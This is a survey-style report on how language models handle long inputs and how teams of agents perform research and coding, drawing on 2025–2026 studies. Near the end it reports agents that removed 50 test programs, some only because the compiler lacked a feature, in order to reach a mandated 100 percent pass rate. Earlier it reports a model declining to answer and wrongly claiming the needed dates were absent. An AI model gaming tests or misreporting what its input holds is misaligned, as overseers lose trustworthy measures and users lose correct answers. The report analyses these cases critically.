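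GPT-4o also wrote two questions about each chunk, one on its meaning and one on its events. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, then answered each question with the entire book in their input. Recall at each level is

Recall = facts at that level that appear in the answer / all facts at that level

The table gives the range across the six models. The last two columns show how much recall differed between the best and worst fifths of the book, with the results of all six models combined.

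| Level | Recall, questions on meaning | Recall, questions on events | Gap by position, meaning | Gap by position, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.76–0.90 | 0.77–0.95 | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| Branch | 0.43–0.54 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.054 | 0.128 |
| Leaf | 0.11–0.27 | 0.15–0.38 | 0.056 | 0.103 |

Even the best result at the leaf level included fewer than two in five details. Some omissions are normal, because a good answer about a scene doesn't list everything in it. Longer answers contained hardly any more of the details, so short answers were not the cause. But Deng and colleagues didn't give the models each chunk alone, so their figures can't show how many details the models lost because the rest of the book was in the input.

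Recall was lower for chunks between about 20 and 80 percent of the way through the book, a pattern known as "lost in the middle" after an earlier paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. Leaf-level recall there was up to 0.10 lower than at the beginning or end, which is a large relative loss because leaf-level recall was low everywhere. Bigger models had higher recall overall but were about as sensitive to position as smaller ones.

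HAMLET tests how well a model that reads the full text retrieves local content at three levels of detail. Despite their names, the levels do not measure understanding of the book as a whole, so holistic tasks in the strict sense remain untested. A root is the theme of a few pages, and a model can score well by finding those pages and summarizing them. A theme that develops over the entire novel would not appear in any of the trees.

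### What happens as the input grows

Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, point out that a model that can accept long inputs doesn't necessarily handle them well. Fu and colleagues compared summaries written from the full text with summaries written from memory, and the judges often preferred the ones from memory for *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet*. *Hamlet* fits easily into any current context window, so length can't be the whole explanation for that play. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to give models the same task with different amounts of surrounding text.

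In NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues used four short story collections to compare how well models judged the same claims when given only the relevant story, about 21,000 tokens, or the entire collection, about 129,000. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on pairs was as much as 44.5 points lower with the entire collection. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but substantial losses, while the Gemini models were fairly steady. Splitting a collection helps even when everything fits, because the other stories are irrelevant to the claim, but with a novel, nobody knows in advance which chapters can safely be removed.

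Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models in this way, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all became less reliable as inputs grew. In its needle tests, accuracy fell faster when the planted sentence had little in common with the question's wording. It also fell when the text contained similar but wrong sentences. For example, if the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the text might also include advice from a professor. Novels contain many such near matches because the same characters meet repeatedly in the same places.

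A more realistic test used 306 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. The gap between the two versions was largest for the Claude models, mostly because they tended to decline to answer when unsure.

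People who knew the answers had chosen the 300 relevant tokens. A real system would have to find them itself, so this result does not show that it should split the conversation. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its results show that irrelevant text harms performance, but whether splitting helps depends on how much relevant text the system loses when it removes the rest.

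Chroma moved the planted sentence to 11 different positions and saw no notable difference, so it didn't find the dip in the middle that Deng and colleagues report. Position did matter when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. The effect of position apparently depends on the task as well as the model, and Chroma doesn't offer a mechanism for any of these losses. Counterintuitively, all 18 models found the planted sentence more often when the sentences around it were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

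### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose on long inputs. In the *SagaScale* tests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were less accurate on longer novels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same up to a million tokens. Searching didn't avoid the problem, since a longer book contains more wrong passages that a search can return. Accuracy across all the books was lower than across only those under 128,000 tokens, by 6.3 points for whole-novel reading and 5.5 points for repeated searches.

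The PARSER experiments suggest the same for 2026, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's performance fell far less on long inputs than that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. So context rot still exists, but in the strongest models it can be slight, at least when the answer depends on two short passages.

*Narrative World Model* (2026) tests reading and searching separately, using 176 questions about long fiction. When given the chapters that contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.8 got every question right and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one. When given passages from an ordinary search, both models got 17.6 percent right. Searching a graph of the story's characters and events raised this to 89.8 percent for Opus and 84.1 percent for Gemini. Opus had helped vet the questions, so its perfect score alone is weak evidence that they are answerable, but Gemini's result confirms that they are. Almost all the difficulty was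 therefore in finding the right text. The comparison doesn't include a model given all the chapters, so it doesn't show whether a model that reads the full text can do without the graph.

Questions that a few chapters can answer are also easier for these models than checking a summary against a whole novel. In the *LongNovel* tests, GPT-5.2 misjudged about a quarter of the summaries, even though it had the whole text in its input and no earlier call could have lost a passage.

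## Lead agents and workers in research tasks, 2025 and 2026

The web is too large to fit in any context window, so a model can't answer a research question by reading everything in one pass. It also can't know in advance which pages it will need. Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Claude's Research feature, an orchestrator-worker system whose workers search the web and other sources.

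### How the research system works

The lead agent first plans how to answer the user's question. It saves the plan to memory outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan might be lost. The lead then creates workers and gives each one part of the question. Each worker runs its own searches in a separate context, evaluates the results and returns its findings. The lead combines the findings and decides whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it changes the plan or creates more workers. At the end, another agent searches the report and the documents for the passages that support each claim, and adds the citations.

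Unlike map-reduce readers, which all get the same question once, these workers get different tasks, and later tasks can depend on earlier findings. Anthropic gives the example of naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team of agents divided the work and found the correct answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The task covers a lot of material, but a worker can research each company without knowing what was found about the others.

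The lead agent is a coordinator that works from the question, the plan and condensed findings, without the sources themselves. It keeps the plan in an external record. According to OCDevel's account of Anthropic's guidance, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only one or two thousand. A worker that uses 50,000 and returns 1,500 shortens the material by a factor of about 33, compared with 5 to 10 for each call in OpenAI's book summaries. It may lose less information than this ratio suggests, because it is searching for something specific and many of the pages it opens will be irrelevant.

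The condensing is deliberate. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, recommends a separate agent when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results or file contents "you won't reference again". This works if someone can tell in advance what will matter. In the country-house mystery, a worker on the opening chapters would have assumed the stopped clock wouldn't be needed again. The citation agent can't recover such a detail, because it only looks up sources for claims already in the report.

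### Early failures and unsuitable tasks

The programmer Simon Willison quotes the post's list of early mistakes in his commentary, *Anthropic* (2025). Agents created 50 workers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with too many updates. Anthropic corrected these mistakes mainly by rewriting the prompts. The lead now has to give every worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

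According to teaching slides from UT Austin, vague instructions had led workers to duplicate some searches and leave gaps elsewhere. The slides recommend specific requests, such as asking a worker to find the measured costs of agent teams in official Anthropic sources, return at most five claims with the exact supporting passages, and stop after three sources. A worker that can't see the rest of the project needs this much detail to avoid duplicating other workers' searches. The lead therefore has to understand the task well enough to divide it before the research begins.

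Anthropic says teams of agents are poorly suited to tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work. It includes most programming among these tasks, and adds that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. Cognition, which makes a programming agent, objected more generally that it is hard to give each worker the context it needs, according to LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*.

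### A large gain and a large token bill

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. This is apparently a relative gain, so a single-agent score of 40 out of 100 would correspond to a team score of 76. If so, the single agent must have scored below 53, since a higher score would put the team above 100, and this left a lot of room for improvement.

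The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and teams use about 15 times as many. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, puts the ratio between teams and single agents at 3.75. Coleman's *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic guide gives a range of 3 to 10.

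Anthropic then analyzed why performance varied on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 percent. Anthropic concluded that teams of agents work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

This makes it hard to credit the architecture. Only 5 percent of the variance remains for everything else, including how the agents are organized. Organization could still matter more than that, because teams use more tokens than single agents, so some of the effect attributed to tokens may come from the team structure. The 90.2 percent gain doesn't come from a test that separates the two, which would require giving a single agent as many tokens as the team and letting it summarize earlier context whenever its window filled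 up (compaction).

Anthropic would reply that a single agent can't make good use of so many tokens, and that separate contexts make it possible to use them. Epoch AI also argues that models in 2025 lacked the long-context abilities needed to use the same number in one context. This is a plausible reason to use a team, but it depends on separate contexts providing extra room, so it gets weaker as single models handle longer inputs. Teams also have a speed advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy, since running several workers and several searches at the same time cut research time by up to 90 percent for complex questions.

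### Six kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the effect of organization while holding prompts, tools and computing budgets equal. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

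One arrangement was a single agent. In another, independent workers attempted the task and the system joined their outputs together without comparing them. In the centralized arrangement, a lead agent directed the workers and checked their results. In the decentralized one, workers debated with each other without a lead, and a hybrid combined the lead with some discussion among workers. The table gives the single agent's score and the relative change with two of the team arrangements:

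| Task | Single agent | Independent workers | Workers with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Averaged over all tasks and team arrangements, the change was −0.3 percent. The records of individual attempts help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one worker could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, while a single agent examined less material within the same budget. In Minecraft, a single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. In a team, the lead agent assigned one worker to research the recipe,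 another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

In web research, the task closest to what Anthropic's system does, a lead agent brought almost no improvement. Worker agents that debated without a lead did 9 percent better than a single agent. This gain is far below Anthropic's 90.2 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. With only a few thousand reasoning tokens per attempt, a team can't benefit from its main advantage, the ability to use many more tokens.

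The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Single agents and teams of workers with a lead had nearly the same average success rate, at 46.6 and 46.3 percent, but the paper reports about three times as many successes per token for the single agents. For both results to be true, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. In that case, the teams' losses look worse, and some of their gain in financial analysis may come from extra computation.

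The paper's most striking figures concern what it calls error amplification, which is 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for workers with a lead. These numbers do not mean that teams made 17 or 4 times as many mistakes. They are estimates, derived from the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work arises from failures between agents. The ratio of failed tasks is much smaller:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

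Kim and colleagues estimated this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply 1.18 for independent workers, who succeeded 37.0 percent of the time, and 1.01 for workers with a lead. The larger estimates also didn't help predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

### What the lead contributes

The gap between 37.0 and 46.3 percent still suggests that something has to compare the workers' results before the system gives an answer. This doesn't have to be a lead agent, since workers who debated among themselves succeeded 47.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than those with a lead. Kim and colleagues also measured how often agents failed to use facts that had come up earlier in the task. The rate was 24.1 percent for independent workers, 11.2 percent for debating workers and 8.3 percent for workers with a lead.

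In teams with a lead, few failures counted as coordination failures. Kim and colleagues built on the taxonomy of Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), who identified 14 ways agent teams fail and treated misalignment between agents as one broad group. In Kim and colleagues' study, misread messages, conflicts over who does what and similar problems occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent with a lead, 3.2 percent in debates and 12.4 percent in the hybrid. This category is narrow and leaves out cases where a worker omits a necessary fact from its findings and the lead reads them correctly.

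The researchers also mixed strong and weak models in the web research task. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak lead did better than teams with weak workers and a strong lead. One possible explanation is that the workers decide what to keep from the sources, and a better lead can't recover what they leave out. When the workers were strong, replacing a strong lead with a weak one raised the score from 32 to 42 percent for Anthropic's models but lowered it for OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic's own system uses the stronger model as the lead. These results come from a single benchmark.

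Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. The pattern held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work, but the statistical evidence for it weakened when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. If the pattern holds more widely, then as models improve, teams will be useful mainly for the tasks that a single agent still usually fails.

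### The same amount of thinking

Another equal-budget comparison removes web search and tools altogether. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited only thinking tokens, the ones a model uses for reasoning before it answers. They used questions that take several steps, including the four-step questions in MuSiQue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

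| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

Teams outscored the single agent only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With 10,000 tokens, debate nearly matched the single agent on average, as did two other arrangements in which every worker received the whole question. The two arrangements that divided the question stayed about 3 to 4 points behind. Results varied by model. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek's model scored 41.7 percent alone and 36.0 percent in debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in debate.

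The agents didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a team working in sequential steps. The team therefore appears to have produced about twice as much reasoning without doing better. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to think longer improved Gemini's results on MuSiQue but generally not those of the other models.

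Tran and Kiela also examined the sequential team's errors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly and 72 that only the team did. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. More often, the team never reached it. Its workers considered almost twice as many people, places and things as the single agent did, and drifted away from the conditions in the question. This breadth helped the team on the 72 questions, where the single agent tended to explore too little.

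Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, the same theorem that rules out recovering lost details from a running summary. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that the agents in a team write from that context. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader with C can always do at least as well as an ideal reader with M, because it could write the messages itself and then answer from them. This requires the single agent to use its whole context well and the team to have no other source of information. Workers who search the web bring in pages that the single agent never read, so the inequality doesn't decide between them.

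Tran and Kiela damaged the input to test what happens when an agent can't use its context well. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 percent the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. Web search results are much more like these irrelevant sentences than random tokens, so the experiment offers little support for using a team just to cope with distractions.

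### How much work can be divided this way

Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks can be divided into subtasks that don't need much shared context. It calls the fraction an open problem and offers no measurement, but points out that workers can occasionally exchange context. It also expects developers to train models to divide work and coordinate, instead of relying on prompts that prescribe each agent's role.

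The results by task type give this view limited support. Only financial analysis showed a large gain. The office tasks, probably the closest to ordinary business work, improved by 6 percent at best. However, six benchmarks can't represent the whole economy, and equal budgets exclude the extra spending that Epoch AI counts as a benefit of teams. A customer who needs a better answer and can pay for it may still prefer the team. But if most work divided easily, one would expect gains on more than one or two of the six benchmarks.

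Anthropic itself has since become more cautious about using multiple agents. An Anthropic guide, quoted by the Korean blogger panicdev in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (2026), describes teams of developers who spent months on elaborate systems and then got equivalent results from one agent with a better prompt. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published in October, reports that in several companies a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed frequently outperformed a set of specialized agents, often faster and at lower cost. Many companies had given each department its own agent. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) lists two of the resulting problems: every handover is a summary that loses details, and each department tests its own part while nobody measures the overall result. Anthropic gives no scores for these comparisons, and it still uses a team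 of agents for its research system. It recommends separate agents when a long context measurably hurts performance, when tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent has trouble with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

Results with newer models depend heavily on the task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and shared their findings in a forum. The figures here come from a Chinese digest of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026). The coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were in parts of the code that the separate agents were not instructed to search. In the parts that both groups covered, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw but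 found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

A second experiment divided the facts needed for a decision among the agents, so that none started with all of them. Even after talking to each other, the best groups chose the right option only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. The agents had to combine the facts to reach the answer, whereas an agent can usually find one security flaw without knowing about another.

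Separate agents may also have separate goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. When the agents shared a budget, it helped to appoint a leader and state the priorities clearly. Some of the loss may come from the agents serving different users, so this is weaker evidence about dividing a single task. But much economically relevant work does involve people with different priorities.

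The most impressive example on Epoch AI's side is from November 2026. Anthropic reports that 1,000 agents, sharing a database and using a preliminary version of its model Claude Fable 5.2, reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formal mathematics suits this kind of work unusually well because a proof checker can verify each intermediate result separately, and an agent using a result needs only its exact statement, however long its proof. The findings that a research worker sends to its lead have no such guarantee of correctness.

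## Many agents writing one program, 2025 and 2026

Research agents can read different web pages without affecting each other, but agents that write parts of one program have to produce parts that fit together. Their instructions never cover everything that has to match. Suppose a lead agent asks one worker to write the part of an online shop that stores prices and another to write the checkout. The first stores prices in cents, and the second assumes they are in dollars. Each part passes its own tests, but a $10 shirt now costs $1,000. The lead could have specified the unit, but the parts also have to agree on time zones, rounding, error messages and names, and programmers make hundreds of such choices without noticing. In 2025 LangChain concluded that multi-agent systems are easier to build when the agents mainly read than when they write.

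### The case for a single writer

The best-known argument against dividing this kind of work is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", published in June 2025, a day before Anthropic described its research system. Its author, Walden Yan, co-founded Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A lead agent assigns the background and pipes to one agent and the bird to another, and each receives only the lead's instructions. In an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan says the first agent might build something like a Mario game while the second draws a bird from a different game.

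Yan's first principle, according to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, is that agents should share their full records, not just individual messages. A record includes the files an agent has opened, the questions it has asked and the answers it got. With these records, both agents would know that the game is Flappy Bird. But Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that the job still fails, less obviously, when both agents have the full task. They can't see each other's unfinished work, so they may choose different styles or write the same function twice. Yan's second principle is therefore that actions carry unstated decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

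He recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with everything it has done so far in its context. This is slower, and a long task overflows the context window, so he suggested using a separate model to compress the history for long tasks. Cognition trained one. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, objected that a system with such a compressor is already a multi-agent system. The compressor can lose a decision, just as the summaries of novels lost clues, but it can't add a conflicting decision because it writes no code.

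Yan argued from experience and gave no measurements. Some of that experience came from programming tools in which a large model described a change in words and a small model made the edit. Arize's *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes him as saying that slight ambiguities in the description led the small model to make wrong edits. These errors arose because the description left out too much, not because of parallel work, since the two models worked one after the other. Yan also limited his claim to 2025. He expected agents to settle conflicts by talking, as human engineers do, once individual models were more capable.

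### What Cognition changed in 2026

Yan published a follow-up, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", on April 22, 2026, and Cognition (2026) announced that it now used a few multi-agent systems in Devin. On its blog, Cognition summarizes its new position as "a narrower class works", meaning systems in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes.

*Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (ZenML, 2026) describes one such arrangement, for code review. Devin writes a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), and a separate agent looks for mistakes in it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58 percent of them severe. It starts without the writer's history, reads only the changes, and looks up whatever else it needs in the code. This departs from Yan's first principle. Cognition's explanation is that a model reasons better with a short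 context, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions will question choices the writer accepted, including insecure designs the user requested. The writer then decides which findings to act on, because it has the user's instructions. Cognition doesn't report how a reviewer with the full history would have performed.

In a second arrangement, the writer can call another model for advice. This worked poorly when the writer was Cognition's small model SWE-1.5, which often failed to identify when it needed help or what question to send. It worked better between leading models with different strengths. Cognition found that the writer should send its entire context with a broad question such as "what should I do?", since a model that can't work out a problem is likely to send the wrong narrow question.

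The third arrangement is harder to reconcile with a single writer because several agents write at once. A manager agent divides up a job that might take a week, such as moving several services to a new system, and assigns the parts to other copies of Devin, which work in parallel on separate virtual machines. The parts may be large enough to have few connections between them, but ZenML says it is still unsolved how one copy should report a discovery that affects the others' work, which is the Flappy Bird problem on a larger scale. Cognition rejects looser networks of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction".

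Cognition divides reading among agents more freely than writing. Its security scanner splits an entire codebase among parallel agents and combines their findings. The scanner found 72 percent of a set of real, known vulnerabilities, according to ZenML's *Agentic MapReduce for Whole-Codebase Security Scanning* (2026).

### Agents of equal rank

Other developers let many agents write at once without a fixed division of the work. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one of them could change at a time. Some agents held the file too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

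In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a discussion forum and a shared repository for the project's files. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but many conflicted with each other and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their pull requests accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic measured this overlap by the share of an agent's files that other agents had written. Only agents running Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of work on shared files.

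All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had incomprehensible interfaces. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, and a single agent might have done no better, so splitting the work may not have been the cause. The result does show that agents can avoid conflicts between files without agreeing on what makes a good game.

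### A project that outlasts its agents

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoX Genesis, which has a strict hierarchy and keeps almost everything in the repository. Each agent usually works for less than 15 minutes, and the system then discards its conversation. Later agents know about its work only through the code, tests and notes it left.

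An agent starts from a pair (v, p), where v is an accepted version of the whole project and p is one of its directories. The agent can read everything in version v, but its task is limited to p. Its prompt includes the CONTEXT.md files on the path from the top directory down to p. These contracts describe what each part must provide and what it can expect from others. A manager agent can assign work in a subdirectory to another agent, which can divide it further. The agents at the bottom write and test code in separate copies of the project.

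When an agent finishes, it returns its changes and a report to the manager that assigned the work. The manager checks them against the compiler's error messages, the existing tests and the limits of the task, then accepts them, asks for improvements or rejects them. Only accepted changes become part of the next version.

Genesis tries to catch the conflicts that Yan described when the changes come back. It doesn't prevent them, because agents working in parallel from the same version still can't see each other's unfinished code. In the online shop, a contract might specify that prices are in cents. If it didn't, a test that buys a shirt could reveal a mismatch in units. Without such a contract or test, the error would get into the accepted version.

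In the largest experiment, Genesis wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The repository initially held two configuration files and no code. After 123 hours and 1,019 recorded agent episodes, it held 248,989 lines of text, of which 219,676 were Rust code. Using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $44.38. The cost was low mostly because of the choice of model, since an earlier compiler that Genesis built with GLM 5.2 cost $763.

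The finished compiler passed all 220 cases in one public test suite and 32 of 36 in another. Huang and colleagues also tracked its results on 100 randomly generated programs, comparing each program's output with the output when compiled by Clang, an established C compiler. At first 61 passed, 29 failed to compile, six gave wrong results and four ran out of time. After agents repaired the compiler, 93 passed, and the other seven ran out of time with Clang too. Neither these repairs nor a later revision broke any program in the set that had already passed, although no agent remembered the earlier repairs.

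An agent could open any file, but no agent had the whole compiler in its context at once. Genesis compressed an agent's context once it reached 150,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per line, the Rust code alone is about 2.2 million tokens, almost fifteen times that limit. The top-level manager came closest to having an overview of the whole program, and it worked from the specification, the contracts and the reports it received.

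People had already settled much of what the manager needed to know. The specification named the target processors, the general design and the test suites, and Clang provided correct answers for any test program. Compilers have also long been divided into parts that read the source code, optimize it and produce machine instructions. A less familiar kind of program would leave the manager with more to work out. The compiler shows that short-lived agents can build such a program, but Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once and didn't compare Genesis with another arrangement, so we don't know whether a single agent would have done worse.

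### One agent with a tree of subtasks

*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single writer and changes what stays in its context. A programming agent normally adds every file it reads and every error message to one growing history. Compaction and similar methods often shorten this history mid-task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent inspected nine files, and the system replaced the record of this inspection with a summary. The agent then reread parts of seven of the files, and later read seven again, because it still needed them for unfinished work.

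With Spine, the agent marks where each subtask begins and ends. Subtasks can contain smaller ones, so the record forms a tree. Before every call, a program assembles the context from the items in the tree, Y₁ to Yₙ, in order:

context = h(Y₁) · h(Y₂) · … · h(Yₙ)

The dots join the pieces together. For a message that belongs to unfinished work, h returns the message itself. For an open subtask, it returns the task description, and for a completed subtask, it returns only the result that the agent wrote on finishing. The full details of completed subtasks stay in the tree, outside the context.

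One task was to update Nushell, a program for typing commands to a computer. While changing the part that interprets commands, the agent opened a subtask to test its changes. When the tests passed, a short result replaced the test output, and the agent continued working on that part with its details still in context. Once it finished that part, its context shrank from 65,815 to 19,207 tokens, and the remaining changes stayed on its list.

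Xiang and colleagues tested this on SWE-Milestone, where agents make a series of dependent changes to seven real projects. The score combines tests of new functions with tests that old ones still work. All five systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its programming tool Codex:

| System | Score | Milestones completed, of 98 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with its usual compaction | 38.1% | 14 | $681 |
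| Removing material judged redundant | 36.5% | 12 | $1,099 |
| One level of subtasks | 37.1% | 13 | $596 |
| Recursive subagents | 42.4% | 17 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6% | 19 | $461 |

The recursive subagent system also isolated each subtask's details, but by starting a new agent for every subtask. It scored practically the same as Spine, but Spine cost 73.7 percent less. The subagent system made 32,650 model requests, compared with Spine's 8,792. In one milestone the parent agent tried fourteen times to create a subagent and made twelve calls just to wait for results. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* mentions similar waste in teams with separate agents for planning, execution and review. Those teams used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

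The result supports Yan on cost more than on quality. If extra writers had made many conflicting decisions, the subagents should have scored lower than Spine. But the parent waits for each result before continuing, which leaves little opportunity for such conflicts, so the experiment hardly tests parallel writing. The ordinary Codex agent also worked in a single thread and scored lower than both, which suggests that a single thread is not enough on its own to reach their scores.

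Xiang and colleagues ran two further tests on three of the projects. In the first, they removed the markers that tell the agent which subtasks are open, and the scores fell from 36.4 to 29.0 percent, from 72.4 to 67.2 percent and from 33.7 to 27.5 percent. Contexts became 64 to 97 percent longer, apparently because the agent lost track of its place and closed subtasks late. In the second, they limited the tree to one level, which lowered the scores by similar amounts. These results indicate that the agent benefits from an explicit record of what work is unfinished and what each piece belongs to, even when the program itself is in the repository.

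A short result can omit a decision that matters later. For example, an agent might choose to store prices in cents but end that subtask with only "tests pass". When it later writes the checkout, its context may no longer include that choice. It can reread the code, but only if something prompts it to check.

### What a repository can check

A repository is an external record, like the program variables in which recursive language models keep a text, but a computer can also run its contents. When a Rust compiler builds the project, it compares every use of a function with the function's definition, whichever agents wrote them. Tests then run many parts together. The compiler and tests can therefore find many mismatches between files that no agent has read together, whereas in the book summaries a contradiction was detectable only if both passages were in the same call.

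A repository with tests therefore does part of an integrating component's job. It stores the whole program and rejects some parts that don't fit, but managers still have to decide what to build next. It catches only the faults that a compiler or a test can detect. For example, the compiler would accept the shop's mistake if both agents had stored the price as an ordinary whole number, and it would accept a Mario background in Flappy Bird.

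Another Genesis project shows how large this gap can be. Its renderer, which draws three-dimensional scenes in a web browser, passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages of standard tests. Yet in archived comparisons of complete images, only 16 of 38 selected scenes from one graphics library and 13 of 16 from another met the criteria for a match. The standard tests mostly check single operations, and small errors in several of them can add up to a visibly different picture. Between two versions, the renderer began passing 39 pages of the newer standard that it had previously failed, but began failing five that it had passed.

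Agents can also change the tests. The compiler that GLM 5.2 had written passed 1,558 of 1,870 test programs. Huang and colleagues had fresh agents continue work on it and told them to reach a 100 percent pass rate. The agents fixed the testing software, which had wrongly failed 190 programs. In the branch that used DeepSeek, they also removed 50 programs from the set and then passed all the remaining 1,820. They documented their reasons. Some were good, such as that a test was meant for a different processor, but they removed other tests because the compiler didn't support a feature. Later agents inherit the shorter list as the standard for their own work.

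### Why a novel has no compiler

Suppose three agents each write a third of the country-house mystery at the same time. If the first agent leaves out the scene in which the housekeeper stops the clock, the detective's accusation has no basis, but no program will reject the book. A lead agent could prevent this by putting the clock in the outline and having a model check that the scene is there. It could do the same for ages, dates and who was in which room. Like software tests, these checks cover only what somebody thought to list. They are less reliable than tests because a model has to carry them out, and models still make many mistakes when they check summaries against novels.

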